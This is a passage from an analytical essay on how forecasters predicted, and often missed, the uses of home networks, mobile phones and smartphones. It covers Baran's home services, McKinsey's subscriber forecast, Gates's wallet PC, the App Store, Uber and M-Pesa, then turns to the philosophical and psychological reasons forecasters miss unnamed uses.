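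A different count might combine some uses and divide the newer ones more finely. Combining mail with video calls, films with music, and shopping with booking reduces the ten clear matches to seven. Social networks become four uses: keeping up with friends, joining groups, following public figures and sharing photographs. Posting amateur video and watching it count as two. On this count, the forecasters clearly named seven of 17 uses, or 41 per cent.

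The 41 and 70 per cent figures describe the same forecasts. Comments on the Boing Boing article show the same problem. One reader lists pornography among the uses Baran missed, then, apparently the same reader, in a later comment, decides that "plays and movies from a video library" covers it.

Bresnahan asks whether a forecast was specific enough for someone to invest in, which is one way to choose between the readings. An investor who read Baran's entry on restaurants in 1971 would have known what kind of service to build, but could have read "plays and movies" without thinking of a website where anybody can upload videos. By this standard, counting the broad categories gives the forecasters too much credit, and coverage of about 60 per cent seems fairer than 70. A plain count also gives restaurant bookings the same weight as social networks, so it understates the share of what people now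 do online that the forecasters missed.

### The uses that came closest to being missed

Baran's forecast only partly matches search engines because he assumed that a librarian or a company would keep a catalogue of what was on the network. His thirtieth service was an index of the other services with their prices, and his library had a "librarian computer" that would help people browse. Search engines became necessary because millions of people could publish without telling any librarian, so a program had to find what they had written. A forecaster who did not expect so many publishers had little reason to think of such a program.

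The 1982 study came close to predicting social networks. Its researchers expected people to choose their friends and peer groups electronically, by interest and skill instead of age and class, and thought that ties with traditional groups might break down. This describes online forums well but leaves out the personal page, the public list of friends and the company that owns them all. It also does not suggest that people would use the network largely to keep up with relatives and old classmates.

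Online groups of this kind already existed on a small scale. Weinstein was writing to one, a mailing list whose members were arguing with strangers about a study of how people would use computer networks. A forecaster could have learned a good deal about what households would do with a terminal by watching the people who already had one.

Neither forecast contains amateur video. The obstacle was partly technical, since by Baer's estimate enough memory chips to hold a single television picture would have cost several thousand dollars in 1978. But Baran did not limit himself to what was affordable. He assumed a video library of every play and film, which was far beyond the equipment of 1970, and he seems to have assumed that professionals would supply the films. Baran's households never publish anything, but they do send letters and take part in meetings, so a Boing Boing reader went too far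 in writing of these services that "the user in this is always just a passive consumer".

Open-source collaboration, in which volunteers write software or an encyclopaedia together and give it away, is the clearest omission. Its absence is surprising because the forecasters anticipated most of its elements. The institute's researchers listed programmers and software writers first among the people who would work from home, and they expected people with the same specialised interests to find one another. But they assumed the programmers would be paid, and Baran's title for working from home was "Paid Work at Home". As with the rearranged electric factory, the missing idea was mostly about how people would organise their work, since volunteers could share a program without any new machine.

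Advertising is a way of paying for services rather than a use, and the forecasters did well on it. Baran expected the network to deliver advertising as mass mail and alerts about special sales. By 1982 the institute's researchers were calling advertisers the "key driving force", since their money would reduce what subscribers paid. Weinstein disagreed. He thought advertisers needed better displays and longer messages than videotex could offer, so most services would have to charge. He was right about videotex, but advertising later paid for search engines, social networks and much else.

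The researchers also knew that information about people's preferences would leave the home. The newspaper accounts describe this as a danger to privacy and, separately, describe advertising as a source of money. They do not mention the business that eventually combined the two, in which companies use what they learn about each person to decide which advertisements to show. Watkins had likewise failed to combine wireless telephones with opera by telephone.

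### Harms from companies and harms from other users

Baran's descriptions contain almost nothing about harm, which is unsurprising in a market survey. He writes that cashless payments would leave "a permanent record" of every purchase, and he presents this as a convenience.

The 1982 study's researchers were much more worried. Besides raising privacy concerns, they warned that complicated systems would create new dangers of manipulation "for political or economic gain". According to Walton, they also expected trouble over consumer protection and who could get access. They thought working from home would raise difficult questions about working hours. Weinstein shared the concern about access. He wrote that if these services became necessary for success and only some people could afford them, society would have one more division between rich and poor.

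By the 1990s the worry had shifted to how people would use so much choice. In a 1995 passage in the Elon/Pew Predictions Database, Lewis Branscomb, who directed Harvard's programme on science, technology and public policy, wrote that fast connections could bring the internet to anyone with a television set. Alternatively, home shopping and "a choice among 10,000 movies" could take up so much attention that the hope of a better-informed democracy would fail. He thought the second outcome was a serious danger because companies were investing billions of dollars in entertainment and shopping, far more than anyone was spending on public services.

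Branscomb named the right uses, but doing so in 1995 took much less foresight than it had in 1971, because the World Wide Web was already open to the public. He also treated his two directions as alternatives, whereas most households got the internet along with the shopping and films. He imagined companies and public institutions competing to provide what appeared on the screen and, at least in this passage, did not consider that viewers might provide it themselves.

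The Elon and Pew collection records the speaker, date, topic and original context of each prediction, so it is better suited to measuring coverage than most collections. A researcher could start with a use that later mattered, such as the online encyclopaedia, and look for the earliest person who described it.

Most of the harms in these forecasts come from whoever runs or pays for the network. Companies collect data, manipulators exploit the system, high prices exclude the poor, and entertainment firms crowd out public information. The forecasters wrote much less about harms users do to one another. Baran's list and the accounts of the 1982 study do not mention harassment by strangers, false stories that ordinary people pass on, or criminals who send millions of fraudulent messages. The researchers did foresee narrower news and weaker ties to old friends, which come partly from users' own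 choices, but they pictured individuals choosing from what a service offered.

The harms that forecasters missed therefore have much in common with the uses they missed. A forecaster who expected households to receive films, news and bank statements would worry about the companies that sent them, but would have had to imagine strangers publishing videos before worrying about an abusive one. Forecasters who did not imagine the public publishing its own material also missed benefits such as free encyclopaedias and repair lessons filmed in a garage.

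## Forecasts of mobile phones and smartphones

The 1969 Picturephone forecast for AT&T was far too high. About ten years later, another forecast for the company put the number of American mobile phone subscribers in 2000 at 900,000, but the actual number was 109 million. Both forecasts concerned how many people would buy a device. Forecasters did much better at predicting what people would do with a mobile phone, though they missed some of the largest businesses that companies later built on it.

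### The forecast of 900,000 subscribers

People usually attribute the 900,000 figure to McKinsey, the consulting firm. American Heritage's *The Cell-Phone Revolution* (2025) says that AT&T commissioned the forecast in 1980, while Sheldon Hochheiser, a historian writing for IEEE-USA InSight, dates it to 1983. WINLAB's *McCaw/AT&T History* does not mention McKinsey. It says that Craig McCaw, who ran a cable-television company, found the number in 1981 among projections AT&T had filed with the Federal Communications Commission. If so, Hochheiser's date is too late. McKinsey may have produced the number around 1980 and AT&T may then have included it in the filing, but none of the three accounts quotes the study.

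The reasoning behind the number is harder to trace. According to So What?, a business newsletter, McKinsey pointed to bulky handsets, poor batteries, patchy coverage and high costs. The newsletter is a weak source, since it calls the figure a forecast for the whole world while the historians say it was for the United States, but the reasons are plausible. When cellular service began in 1983, a car phone cost $2,500 and a portable one $4,000, according to IEEE-USA InSight. WGBH's *When Phones Went Mobile* (2016) describes a driver who paid $3,300 for a car phone, including a transmitter the size of a small briefcase in the trunk. Service cost roughly another $2,000 a year.

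In 1980 Americans had about 120,000 mobile phones, all on an older system that used a few powerful transmitters. To reach 900,000 in twenty years, the number had to grow by about 11 per cent a year, but it grew by about 41 per cent. The number of existing customers was a poor guide to demand because the old system had only 54 channels in the country. At least 25,000 people were on waiting lists, some for ten years.

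In 1947, Bell Labs worked out how to solve the shortage of channels. Engineers would divide a city into small cells, each with a weak transmitter, and reuse the same frequencies in cells that did not touch. But a caller driving across town would keep moving between cells, and only fast computers could switch the call each time without interrupting it. Pocket phones also needed better chips and batteries. An engineer who had worked on the early system told American Heritage that without these parts "no one could really imagine the meaning of the word small".

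Later forecasters could see cellular phones in use, and they still guessed low. The table gives the examples that American Heritage collected.

| Forecaster | Forecast of US users | Actual number | Actual number divided by forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| McKinsey, about 1980 | 900,000 in 2000 | 109 million | 121 |
| *Fortune*, 1984 | 1 million at the end of 1989 | 3.5 million | 3.5 |
| Donaldson, Lufkin & Jenrette, 1990 | 56 to 67 million in 2000 | 109 million | 1.6 to 1.9 |
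| Herschel Shosteck Associates, 1994 | 60 to 90 million in 2004 | 182 million | 2 to 3 |

Even the first-year forecast for Chicago looked too low within a week. The operators expected 7,000 to 10,000 subscribers, but 4,000 to 5,000 customers had ordered the service within days of the launch, according to Gregson in *Cellular licenses*.

Motorola, which made the first hand-held cellular phone, did no better than the consultants. *Time*'s *In 1980, Motorola Had No Idea Where the Phone Market Would Be* cites a 1980 magazine table in which the company projected 207,399 phones for 2000. *Time* compares this with the 109 million in use nationally. The comparison is unfair because Motorola's figure covered only ten markets, but the forecast was still far too low. *Time* suggests that Motorola did not foresee how mass production would cut prices, or how much competition would follow the breakup of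 AT&T.

Two people connected with the industry had a better idea of demand. Martin Cooper, who led the work on Motorola's hand-held phone, recalled in RCR Wireless' *15 Years of Cellular Service Shows What Has Changed and What Hasn't* (1999) that he had expected most cellular phones to be portable within five years of the launch. He said that people laughed at him and that it happened sooner. His account deserves some caution because he was recalling his own successful forecast. Robert E. Lee, an FCC commissioner who opposed the technology, worried in the late 1960s that every family might someday believe its car had to have a phone, and he called this "frivolously using spectrum".

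AT&T also got a more sensible answer when it changed the question. Tech Insider's *AT&T survey of demand for wireless communications* describes a 1991 study with more than 1,000 participants. The company estimated that over half of American households would want some kind of personal communications service if such services had already been widely available for ten years. That assumption removed most of the obstacles that had apparently discouraged McKinsey, though widespread demand was also much easier to believe in by 1991.

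McCaw was right to buy licences and made a fortune, even though the forecast he relied on underestimated the market a hundredfold. He thought 900,000 subscribers would justify buying licences, which then cost about $4.50 per resident of the area covered. He used AT&T's data to project cash flows, and bankers lent him money based on those projections. By 1989 he was paying $350 per resident. AT&T had let its own licences go to the regional telephone companies in 1984, and ten years later it bought McCaw's company for more than $11 billion.

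### "You Will" and the wallet PC

In 1993 AT&T ran a series of television advertisements about the future. In each one, AT&T asked viewers whether they had ever done something then rare or impossible, and ended with the words "you will". The examples in KQED's *Virtual Worlds* include cars with digital maps, telephones that show live video, kiosks that sell concert tickets, and a fax sent from the beach. KQED says almost every promise came true, but in a slightly different form. People now buy concert tickets on their phones instead of at kiosks, and they no longer need a fax to send a document from the beach.

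*With Innovation, You Will* (the newsletter longterm, 2025) counts 14 technologies in AT&T's advertisements and considers the last of them to have arrived in 2025, although in its view electronic medical records still fall short of what AT&T showed. That gives a hit rate of at least 13 out of 14, or 93 per cent. Gizmodo's *6 Ways Uncanny AT&T Ads Predicted the Future in 1993* credits the series with predicting "pretty much everything about how we work and live today". This confuses how many of the predictions came true with how much of modern life they covered. The advertisements contain no social networks, for example.

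AT&T wrongly predicted in the advertisements that it would be the company to bring these things to customers. It mostly ended up carrying the data, while other companies, several of which did not yet exist in 1993, made the devices and programs.

Bill Gates, then the head of Microsoft, made the most detailed forecast of the device itself. In *The Road Ahead*, written with Nathan Myhrvold and Peter Rinearson, he described a pocket computer he called the "wallet PC". In *The Future According To Bill Gates* (Gates, 1995), a newspaper excerpt from the book, he predicted that most models would cost about as much as a camera, and a really sophisticated one perhaps $1,000 or more. Some would include cameras and satellite positioning. The table lists the main uses he named.

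| Use Gates named | What happened | Main suppliers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Messages and electronic mail | Ordinary | BlackBerry, then Apple, Google and WhatsApp |
| Spoken directions, traffic reports and nearby restaurants | Ordinary | Google and Apple |
| Taking photographs and carrying thousands of them | Ordinary | Japanese phone makers, then Apple and Samsung |
| Games | Ordinary | Independent developers |
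| Paying in shops | Common, but cash and cards survive | Apple and Google, and Alipay and WeChat in China |
| Sending money to another person | Common | Safaricom in Kenya, Venmo in the United States |
| Showing a ticket at an airport or theatre | Common, but people still queue | Airlines and ticket sellers |
| Opening doors and proving identity | Partly | Hotels, car makers and some governments |
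| Measuring the heart rate | Common, but mostly on watches | Apple, Samsung and others |

Nearly all of these came true in some form, but Microsoft supplied hardly any of them. GeekWire's *The Road Ahead at 30* (2025) attributes this to the "PC" in the name. Microsoft tried to shrink the personal computer to fit in a pocket, and by the time it changed its approach, Apple and Google were on their way to dominating the market. Rinearson still calls the vision "spot on", which is fair as a description of the device.

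Gates made his list by asking what readers already carried. He mentioned keys, money, a watch, a camera, a map, concert tickets and a whistle to summon help, and included all their functions in the computer. His method was much like Baran's for home services and had the same limit. Because it started with objects people already carried, it could hardly have suggested a new way to find a taxi driver.

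Elsewhere the book went beyond existing objects. GeekWire quotes its prediction that children would make their own albums and films and share them over the network with friends and family. Neither Baran nor the 1982 videotex study had clearly mentioned amateur video. The prediction did not extend to sharing films with millions of strangers.

Around 2000, well-informed people still had reason to doubt that phones would do much of this. *A one to one with the future*, a column in The Independent, suggested that phones might offer satellite positioning but said that positioning had always seemed "a technology chasing a market". The Spectator (2000) judged the first phones with internet access a disaster. Their screens were small and their connections slow, and people who got online found nothing to do, because website owners had to rewrite their pages for phones. Phone buyers and website owners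 were each waiting for the other, as in Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model.

### The iPhone without apps

Apple began selling the iPhone in June 2007, for $499 or $599. The company described it as a phone, a music player and "the Internet in your pocket", with email, web browsing and maps, according to MacTech's *iPhone Delivers Up to Eight Hours of Talk Time* (2007). Gates had named most of these uses twelve years earlier. In the spring of 2007, Steve Ballmer, his successor at Microsoft, said the iPhone had no chance of winning a significant share of the market. This was another bad forecast of sales, made when the device's main uses were no longer in doubt.

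At first, Apple did not let other companies write programs that ran directly on the iPhone. Apple's *iPhone to Support Third-Party Web 2.0 Applications* (2007) offered outside developers only web applications, which run inside the browser, and said that this would keep the phone reliable and secure. Steve Jobs, Apple's chief executive, promised that people would be surprised by how good these applications looked. The idea of outside programs was already familiar. RCR Wireless' *iPhone to accept third party apps* (2007) pointed out that other phone makers commonly gave developers the tools to write them.

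Some programmers wrote native applications for the iPhone anyway, at the risk of disabling their phones. Jobs gave in after a few weeks of what Elmer-DeWitt (2007), in *Steve Jobs*, describes as a game of cat and mouse. In an October 2007 letter, he promised developers a software development kit and looked forward to "hundreds of new applications" (TidBITS, *Steve Jobs's iPhone SDK Letter*, 2007). Apple eventually had more than a million applications.

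The App Store opened in July 2008. In its first month, users downloaded more than 60 million programs and spent about $30 million, according to Fortune's *Steve Jobs* (2008). Steve Jobs guessed that it might become a $1 billion marketplace "at some point in time". He also said that Apple had not expected the store to "be this big", according to MacRumors' *Steve Jobs App Store Interview*. Jobs had the best information about the iPhone, yet he underestimated its apps both before the store opened and a month afterwards.

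Apple's *App Store ecosystem reaches record $1.4 trillion as developers continue to thrive* (2026) gives a total for 2025 that is 1,400 times Jobs's guess, but it counts far more than the sale of programs. PocketGamer.biz's *App Store ecosystem drives $1.4 trillion in developer billings and sales* puts digital goods and services, the nearest match to what Jobs was discussing, at $149 billion, about 150 times his guess. Physical goods and services made up another $1.1 trillion. Many of those purchases would have happened without a phone, and Apple has an interest in a large total. Even so, most of the money went through industries that use the smartphone rather than the one that makes it, which is typical of a general-purpose technology.

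Tom Farley, a historian of telephones, did no better at predicting new uses. His article for American Heritage seems to date from about 2007, since it predicts the number of subscribers worldwide for that year. Farley listed ringtones, text messages, games, email and voting for contestants on *American Idol* among the services that phones already offered. He expected their most significant software use by the end of the decade to be phone calls over the internet. People do make such calls, but his article doesn't mention the outside developers who were about to supply most of the new uses.

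### Ride-hailing

Uber started in San Francisco in 2010. Passengers used their phones to request a car, watch it approach on a map, and pay for the ride. The company began with licensed limousines and later added drivers who used their own cars.

Uber depended on several inventions besides the phone. Each phone had to determine its location, which the original iPhone could do only roughly because it had no GPS receiver. Uber also needed digital street maps, software to choose the driver and the route, and mobile data networks that could continuously carry the positions of both the passenger's and driver's phones. It relied on payment from a stored card, and on ratings, which websites such as eBay had already used to help strangers trust each other. Passengers and drivers also needed an easy way to install the app, which the App Store provided.

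The wallet PC that Gates described combined positioning, maps, wireless data and digital money. He imagined asking it for the nearest open Chinese restaurant, but his account does not include asking it for the nearest driver. In August 2008, Jobs also named location-based services as making sense on a phone but not on a desktop computer, Cult of Mac reports. An investor could have learned from either man that location would matter, but could not have learned what kind of company to start.

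In the early 1970s, Motorola's main business was radio systems for dispatchers, including those of taxi companies, and it feared that these customers would switch to AT&T's cellular service. This was partly why it built its own hand-held phone. Motorola was right that cellular phones threatened the taxi radio, but it pictured the same dispatcher calling the same drivers over a different network, much as J. J. Carty had pictured the wireless telephone feeding calls into the wires.

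Transport researchers came closer to forecasting ride-hailing. In the early 1990s, a University of Washington project near Seattle tried to match commuters with shared rides at short notice by telephone and pager. It attracted few riders and lacked most of the complements listed for Uber. On a loose reading, the researchers forecast ride-hailing and tested part of it, but none of the general forecasts of mobile phones discussed above describes such a service.

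### Mobile money in Kenya

Safaricom, Kenya's largest mobile operator, launched M-Pesa in March 2007, three months before the iPhone went on sale. The service let people store money in a phone account and send it to others through a simple menu, even on the cheapest phones. The developers had designed it so that borrowers could repay small loans, but people in the pilot also sent money to each other, and Safaricom advertised the service as a way to send money home.

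People in several African countries had already done something similar with airtime, the prepaid credit for making calls. Someone working in the city could buy airtime and send it to a relative in a village, who used it or sold it for cash. Development researchers noticed this in the early 2000s, so they could see a demand for money transfers that most of the telephone industry had not planned for.

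M-Pesa's complements were mostly organisational. Prepaid service had already brought phones to customers with no bank account or regular income. Safaricom then needed thousands of agents to take cash deposits and pay out withdrawals, and it could recruit shopkeepers who already sold airtime. It also needed a bank to hold customers' money and the central bank's permission for a telephone company to offer the service.

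Gates partly forecast M-Pesa. He wrote that a parent whose son needed money might "digitally slip five bucks" from one wallet PC to the other. M-Pesa's customers sent money to each other in a similar way, so a generous count has to include his forecast. However, Gates expected people to carry digital money on new devices, from cheap smart cards to elaborate wallet PCs, and to spend it through links to shops' computers as cash began to disappear. M-Pesa ran on basic phones and depended on shops where customers could turn their balance back into cash. The forecast probably fails Bresnahan's standard, because an investor who followed it would have developed new devices instead of recruiting shopkeepers to handle cash.

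Gates and AT&T's advertisers foresaw the smartphone and most of its everyday functions 12 to 15 years ahead. They foresaw much less of what companies would do by combining those functions, or of what people without bank accounts would do with a basic phone.

### Radiation, distraction and other harms

Radiation was probably the most famous early worry. In 1993 a Florida man said on national television that a mobile phone had caused his wife's fatal brain tumour, and shares in phone companies fell. Billions of people have since used mobile phones without a clear rise in the rate of brain tumours, so if phones cause any, the effect must be small.

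Forecasters did better at predicting driver distraction, which was easier to foresee because early phones were in cars. In 1997, the Toronto researchers Donald Redelmeier and Robert Tibshirani found that drivers were about four times as likely to crash while using a phone. But the early warnings were mainly about conversation. According to WGBH, the sender of the first text message in 1992 had to type it on a computer because phones had no keyboards. Few people then had reason to worry about drivers reading and typing.

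Forecasters also anticipated theft. The 1980 magazine article that *Time* found raised the possibility that thieves would break into cars for phones, as they had for citizens' band radios. Gates expected criminals to target the wallet PC once it held money, and proposed letting owners cancel the digital keys inside it. Phone makers later added remote locks that work similarly.

Jobs said he was delaying outside apps because of malicious software. He wrote that viruses had already spread from phone to phone over the air, and that the iPhone would be a highly visible target. He also mentioned "privacy attacks", apparently meaning attacks by hostile programs. Much of the later trouble came from ordinary apps that people chose to install, which collected their locations and contacts and passed them to advertisers. The Independent's columnist had also thought about tracking people, but saw it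 as a benefit. He suggested that prison might become almost unnecessary if the authorities always knew where offenders were.

*The Road Ahead* warned of broader dangers, including lost privacy, lost jobs, social isolation and a divide between people with and without access. Rinearson later told GeekWire that he and Gates had written about how good it would be when anyone could reach an audience, but had not thought enough about how this might be "corrosive or negative". The book did say that people might scatter into "a million mediated communities", but Rinearson says neither man foresaw how many would choose to.

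The forecasters also did not predict that people would look at their phones all the time. Gates presented it as an attraction of the wallet PC that people could browse information on it if they were bored in a meeting. By the 2010s parents and schools were worrying about this kind of behaviour, though researchers still disagree about how much smartphones harm concentration or teenagers' mental health.

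Some harms came from businesses that the forecasters had not imagined. New York taxi drivers had borrowed heavily to buy the city's limited licences, and many were ruined when ride-hailing companies brought in thousands of competitors. A forecaster in 1995 who knew all about positioning, maps and digital money would have had no reason to warn the drivers.

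## Whether the missing uses could have been foreseen

Some philosophers and scientists have argued that forecasters are bound to miss some later inventions, because nobody can predict an invention without already having it. Psychologists instead attribute the misses to a bias, in which people give too little weight to anything missing from the list in front of them. Better forecasting methods would hardly help if the first explanation is right, but people may be able to correct a bias.

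### The argument from impossibility

Karl Popper, a philosopher of science, gave the general form of the argument in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He was attacking the belief that history follows laws from which scholars can work out its future course. Slightly shortened, the argument runs:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods.
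3. Therefore, nobody can predict the future course of history.

Anyone who has read about electricity or computing can easily accept the first premise. Popper defends the second by arguing that someone who could work out today what scientists will discover tomorrow would have made the discovery today. He thought some social forecasting was still possible. For example, an economist could test a theory by predicting what would happen under stated conditions.

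Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated the point in *After Virtue* (1981). Someone in the Stone Age predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. A friend asks what a wheel is, so the forecaster has to describe a rim, spokes, a hub and an axle. By giving that description, the forecaster has already invented the wheel, so its invention is no longer a future event that can be predicted.

MacIntyre argues that a forecaster must describe an invention to predict it, and that when the invention consists mainly of a radically new concept, describing it amounts to inventing it. So nobody can predict such an invention before someone invents it. MacIntyre restricted the claim to radically new concepts, but people who retell the argument often forget the restriction.

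Stuart Kauffman, a theoretical biologist, makes a different claim, partly in joint work with Giuseppe Longo and Maël Montévil, about the uses of things that already exist. The standard example in his *Beyond Reductionism Twice* (2013) is a screwdriver, whose uses are indefinite in number and have no natural order. A computer can count through the whole numbers in order, even though they are infinite, but no procedure could run through all of a screwdriver's uses. So nobody can write down the full set of possibilities in advance, and without the full set nobody can assign probabilities across it.

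Kauffman adds that each new use changes what can come next. One of his examples is a book-scanning business that became possible because some people lived in crowded apartments and the iPad had just come out. Its founder scanned his own books to save space, then sold the service to others. In a later commentary, *A Holistic, Non-algorithmic View of Cultural Evolution* (2014), Kauffman imagines someone tying the screwdriver to a stick to spear fish, then renting it out for 5 per cent of the catch. He thinks many innovations are discoveries of new uses like these, rather than new combinations of objects with established uses.

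### Predicting a function without the means

The best reply to MacIntyre is that his forecaster could have made a less specific prediction. Predicting that "someone will find an easier way to move heavy loads over land" does not require the idea of an axle. This is an objection to the premise that forecasters must say what an invention is before they can predict it. They can name a need or a function without specifying how it will be met.

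The reply weakens the step from Popper's second premise to his conclusion, because people can sometimes predict what new knowledge will be used for without knowing its content. Crookes did this for wireless messages, Kahn and Wiener did it with "light pipes", and Baran described most of his home services by function. The reply is consistent with the premise itself, since a forecaster who names a function still does not know what engineers will discover.

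Kauffman's premise about complete lists is probably true, but a forecaster needs only the uses that will matter. Most people can name turning screws, opening paint tins and prying things apart, which account for most of what people do with a screwdriver, even though nobody can list everything a person might do with one. This example makes forecasting look somewhat easier than it is, because people have watched others use screwdrivers, whereas in 1960 nobody had watched anyone use a laser.

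Naming functions also fails when the need does not exist yet. In 1940 nobody needed protection from computer viruses. To name that function, a forecaster would have had to predict computers, then networks linking strangers' computers, then that some of those strangers would write harmful programs. Kauffman's argument is most convincing for chains like this one, in which each invention creates the problem that the next one solves.

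However, the impossibility argument does not explain most of the omissions in the historical record, because many of the missed uses did not require unthinkable concepts. A forecaster could have described the single-storey electric factory, radio broadcasting or open-source software in words that readers of the time understood.

### The car that would not start

In 1978, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published experiments on how people judge what a list leaves out. They used a fault tree, a branching diagram that engineers use to trace the possible causes of a failure, in this case a car that would not start. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reproduces the instructions and the main results.

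The full tree had six named branches (the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief) and a seventh called "all other problems". One group of students saw the full tree, and two other groups saw trees with three branches removed. Everyone estimated how many of every 100 delays came from each branch they saw, with the estimates adding up to 100. The researchers warned them in the instructions that the named categories "probably don't cover all possibilities".

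Students who saw the full tree gave 7.8 per cent to "all other problems" and 39 per cent to the starting system, ignition and mischief together. If students who did not see those three branches had held the same beliefs, they would have given "all other problems" 46.8 per cent. They gave it 14 per cent and spread the rest over the battery, the fuel system and the engine. The researchers also tested professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience.

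| Group shown a shortened tree | People | "Other" if consistent with the full-tree group | "Other" as judged | Share of the missing percentage that reached "other" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Students, without starting system, ignition and mischief | 29 | 46.8% | 14.0% | 16% |
| Students, without battery, fuel system and engine | 26 | 61.1% | 22.7% | 28% |
| Mechanics, without starting system, ignition and mischief | 16 | 44.1% | 21.5% | 41% |

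The last column is calculated from the published means. Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics "almost as insensitive" as lay people, which seems a little harsh. The mechanics moved 41 per cent of the missing share to "other", against 16 per cent for students with the same tree. They still failed to move more than half of it, even though they dealt with the subject at work every day.

In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also gave lower estimates of how often cars fail to start overall. If the same holds for forecasts, someone who reads a short list of uses would underrate the technology as a whole as well as its unnamed uses.

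The experiments measure consistency, not accuracy. Nobody checked how often cars fail to start because of the battery, so the students who saw the full tree may have been wrong as well. The mechanics' groups were also very small, with 13 people seeing the full tree and 16 the shortened one. And the participants already knew about everything on the removed branches, such as the ignition, so they could have been reminded of it. Nobody could have reminded Edison of the compact disc, because it did not exist yet.

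Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, suggest a rival explanation of the result. People begin by giving every listed category an equal share, they argue, then adjust too little for what they know. The equal share is 14 per cent with seven categories and 25 per cent with four. Removing three branches should therefore raise the share given to "all other problems" by a factor of about 1.75, even if nobody thinks about the missing branches. It rose by a factor of 1.8 in the first student group, but by 2.9 in the second. Across five studies, Fox and Clemen found that the bias shrank as people knew more about the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis still showed it.

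The wording of a question can have the same effect as the number of branches. Someone asked whether Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week tends to think of two possibilities, while someone asked which day will be hottest tends to think of seven. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated several 2003 experiments of this type with 603 Americans and mostly found the effect again, though it was usually weaker. Espinosa (2025), in *Understanding probability assessments with partitioned framing*, counts one effect in line with the original, seven smaller ones in the same direction and two indistinguishable from zero.

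Whichever explanation is right, a list of uses affects how much readers expect from the uses it leaves out. If an official report has four headings and a line for "other applications", readers will probably think the applications without their own heading are unimportant, even if the headings were meant only as examples.

### Support theory

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler built a general theory around findings like these. In Tversky and Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994), people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. Each description *A* has a support *s*(*A*), which is how strong the evidence for it seems to the person judging. If exactly one of *A* and *B* is true, the judged probability of *A* is

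*P*(*A*, *B*) = *s*(*A*) / [*s*(*A*) + *s*(*B*)].

The second part of the theory is an inequality. Suppose *B* is a general description, such as "some other use", that covers the specific uses *C* and *D*. Then

*s*(*B*) ≤ *s*(*C* or *D*) ≤ *s*(*C*) + *s*(*D*).

A general description never gets more support than the same possibilities spelled out, and usually gets less. Suppose that in 1962 someone asked an engineer how likely it was that cutting and welding would be the laser's largest business in 1990. In this invented example, cutting and welding has a support of 6 and "some other use" has a support of 4, so the engineer says 6/10, or 60 per cent. The questioner then replaces "some other use" with "telephone calls, surgery, or anything else", whose separate supports are 4, 3 and 2. If the support for the whole list is their sum, 9, the engineer's answer falls to 6/15, or 40 per cent, even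 though the engineer has learned nothing new about lasers.

In the example, "some other use" received 4/9 of the support its parts would have received separately. Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997) call this fraction *w* in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment* and test what makes it smaller. They told 115 Stanford students and staff that a student had one of four majors and had taken a certain course, then asked for the probability of each major separately. The four answers should add up to 100 per cent, but they totalled 100 or less for only seven of the 115 people. The totals were larger when the course was typical of all four majors, as statistics was, than when it was typical of none, as French literature was.

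Koehler and colleagues explain this by supposing that people think less about the alternatives when they have good evidence for the possibility in question. In their model, *w* = 1 − *b* *s*(*A*), where *s*(*A*) is the support for that possibility and *b* is a positive constant, which has to be about 0.093 to match the laser example. If a successful demonstration raised the support for cutting and welding from 6 to 9, with no news about the other uses, *w* would fall to 1/6 and the support for "some other use" would fall from 4 to 1.5. The engineer's probability for cutting and welding would then rise from 60 to 86 per cent, compared with 69 per cent if *w* had stayed at 4/9. On this account, an inventor with a working prototype for one use would be especially likely to neglect the others.

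Medical diagnosis shows more directly what happens when possibilities are listed separately. *Medicine in words and numbers* (2007) describes a survey in which participants read case histories and estimated the probability of several diagnoses. Participants gave the diagnoses covered by "other" a higher total probability when the researchers listed them separately. But the estimates added up to more than 100 per cent even with the short list, so the longer list moved the total further from 100.

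*The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* (2023) suggests why long lists of uses might lead people to overestimate their total probability. In its model, people estimate a probability by imagining a small number of cases, and because the sample is small, they pull their answer towards 50 per cent. Suppose they imagine 18 cases and pull each answer a tenth of the way. They would then estimate a 1 per cent chance as 5.9 per cent. Ten such uses, only one of which can happen, have a true total probability of 10 per cent, but people's estimates would total 59 per cent if they judged each use separately and 14 per cent if they judged the ten as a group. A forecaster who splits "other" into enough pieces could therefore make almost any unlikely future look probable.

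Tversky and Koehler found that the inconsistencies were smaller when people judged frequencies rather than probabilities, so it might help to ask how many cases in a hundred fall under each heading. But the fault-tree participants answered this kind of question and still assigned too few cases to "other".

### How large an allowance to make

People who know about the bias still have to decide how much to allow for unnamed uses. They could estimate the chance that the list is missing at least one important use, which is close to 100 per cent for a general-purpose technology over several decades. They could also estimate the share of important uses that are missing, or the share of the money, time or jobs that the missing uses will eventually account for, which may be much larger or smaller than their share by number.

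The earlier counts for electricity, home networks and the laser give rough figures for the second quantity. Forecasters named about half to two-thirds of the later uses clearly, so an allowance of a third to a half for missed uses would have fitted all three technologies. On generous readings, the allowance falls below 20 per cent for electricity and home networks. But Baran, Crookes and Maiman were unusually good forecasters, and an ordinary forecaster's list would probably have left out more.

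The best-known figure for the third quantity comes from *New Frontiers* (2024), in which David Autor, Caroline Chin, Anna Salomons and Bryan Seegmiller estimated that about 60 per cent of American workers in 2018 had jobs whose titles did not exist in 1940. They identified new titles by comparing successive editions of the index that census clerks use to classify the occupations people write on their forms. The census reports employment for broader occupations, so they estimated the number of people in new titles from how many of each occupation's titles were new.

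If the change had been steady, 60 per cent over 78 years would mean that about 1.2 per cent of the remaining old work gave way to new work each year, or 21 per cent over twenty years. That figure is a poor allowance for unforeseen uses in a twenty-year forecast, because a new job title does not necessarily represent a use that nobody foresaw. The new titles include "sommelier" and "tattooer", though people had long served wine and tattooed one another. Some titles reflect growing incomes or finer specialisation, with no new technology involved. Forecasters had also predicted some of the new work, and nobody in 1940 would have been surprised that the country would one day employ more aircraft designers. The figure also covers the entire economy, so it cannot be used to predict the effects of one technology.

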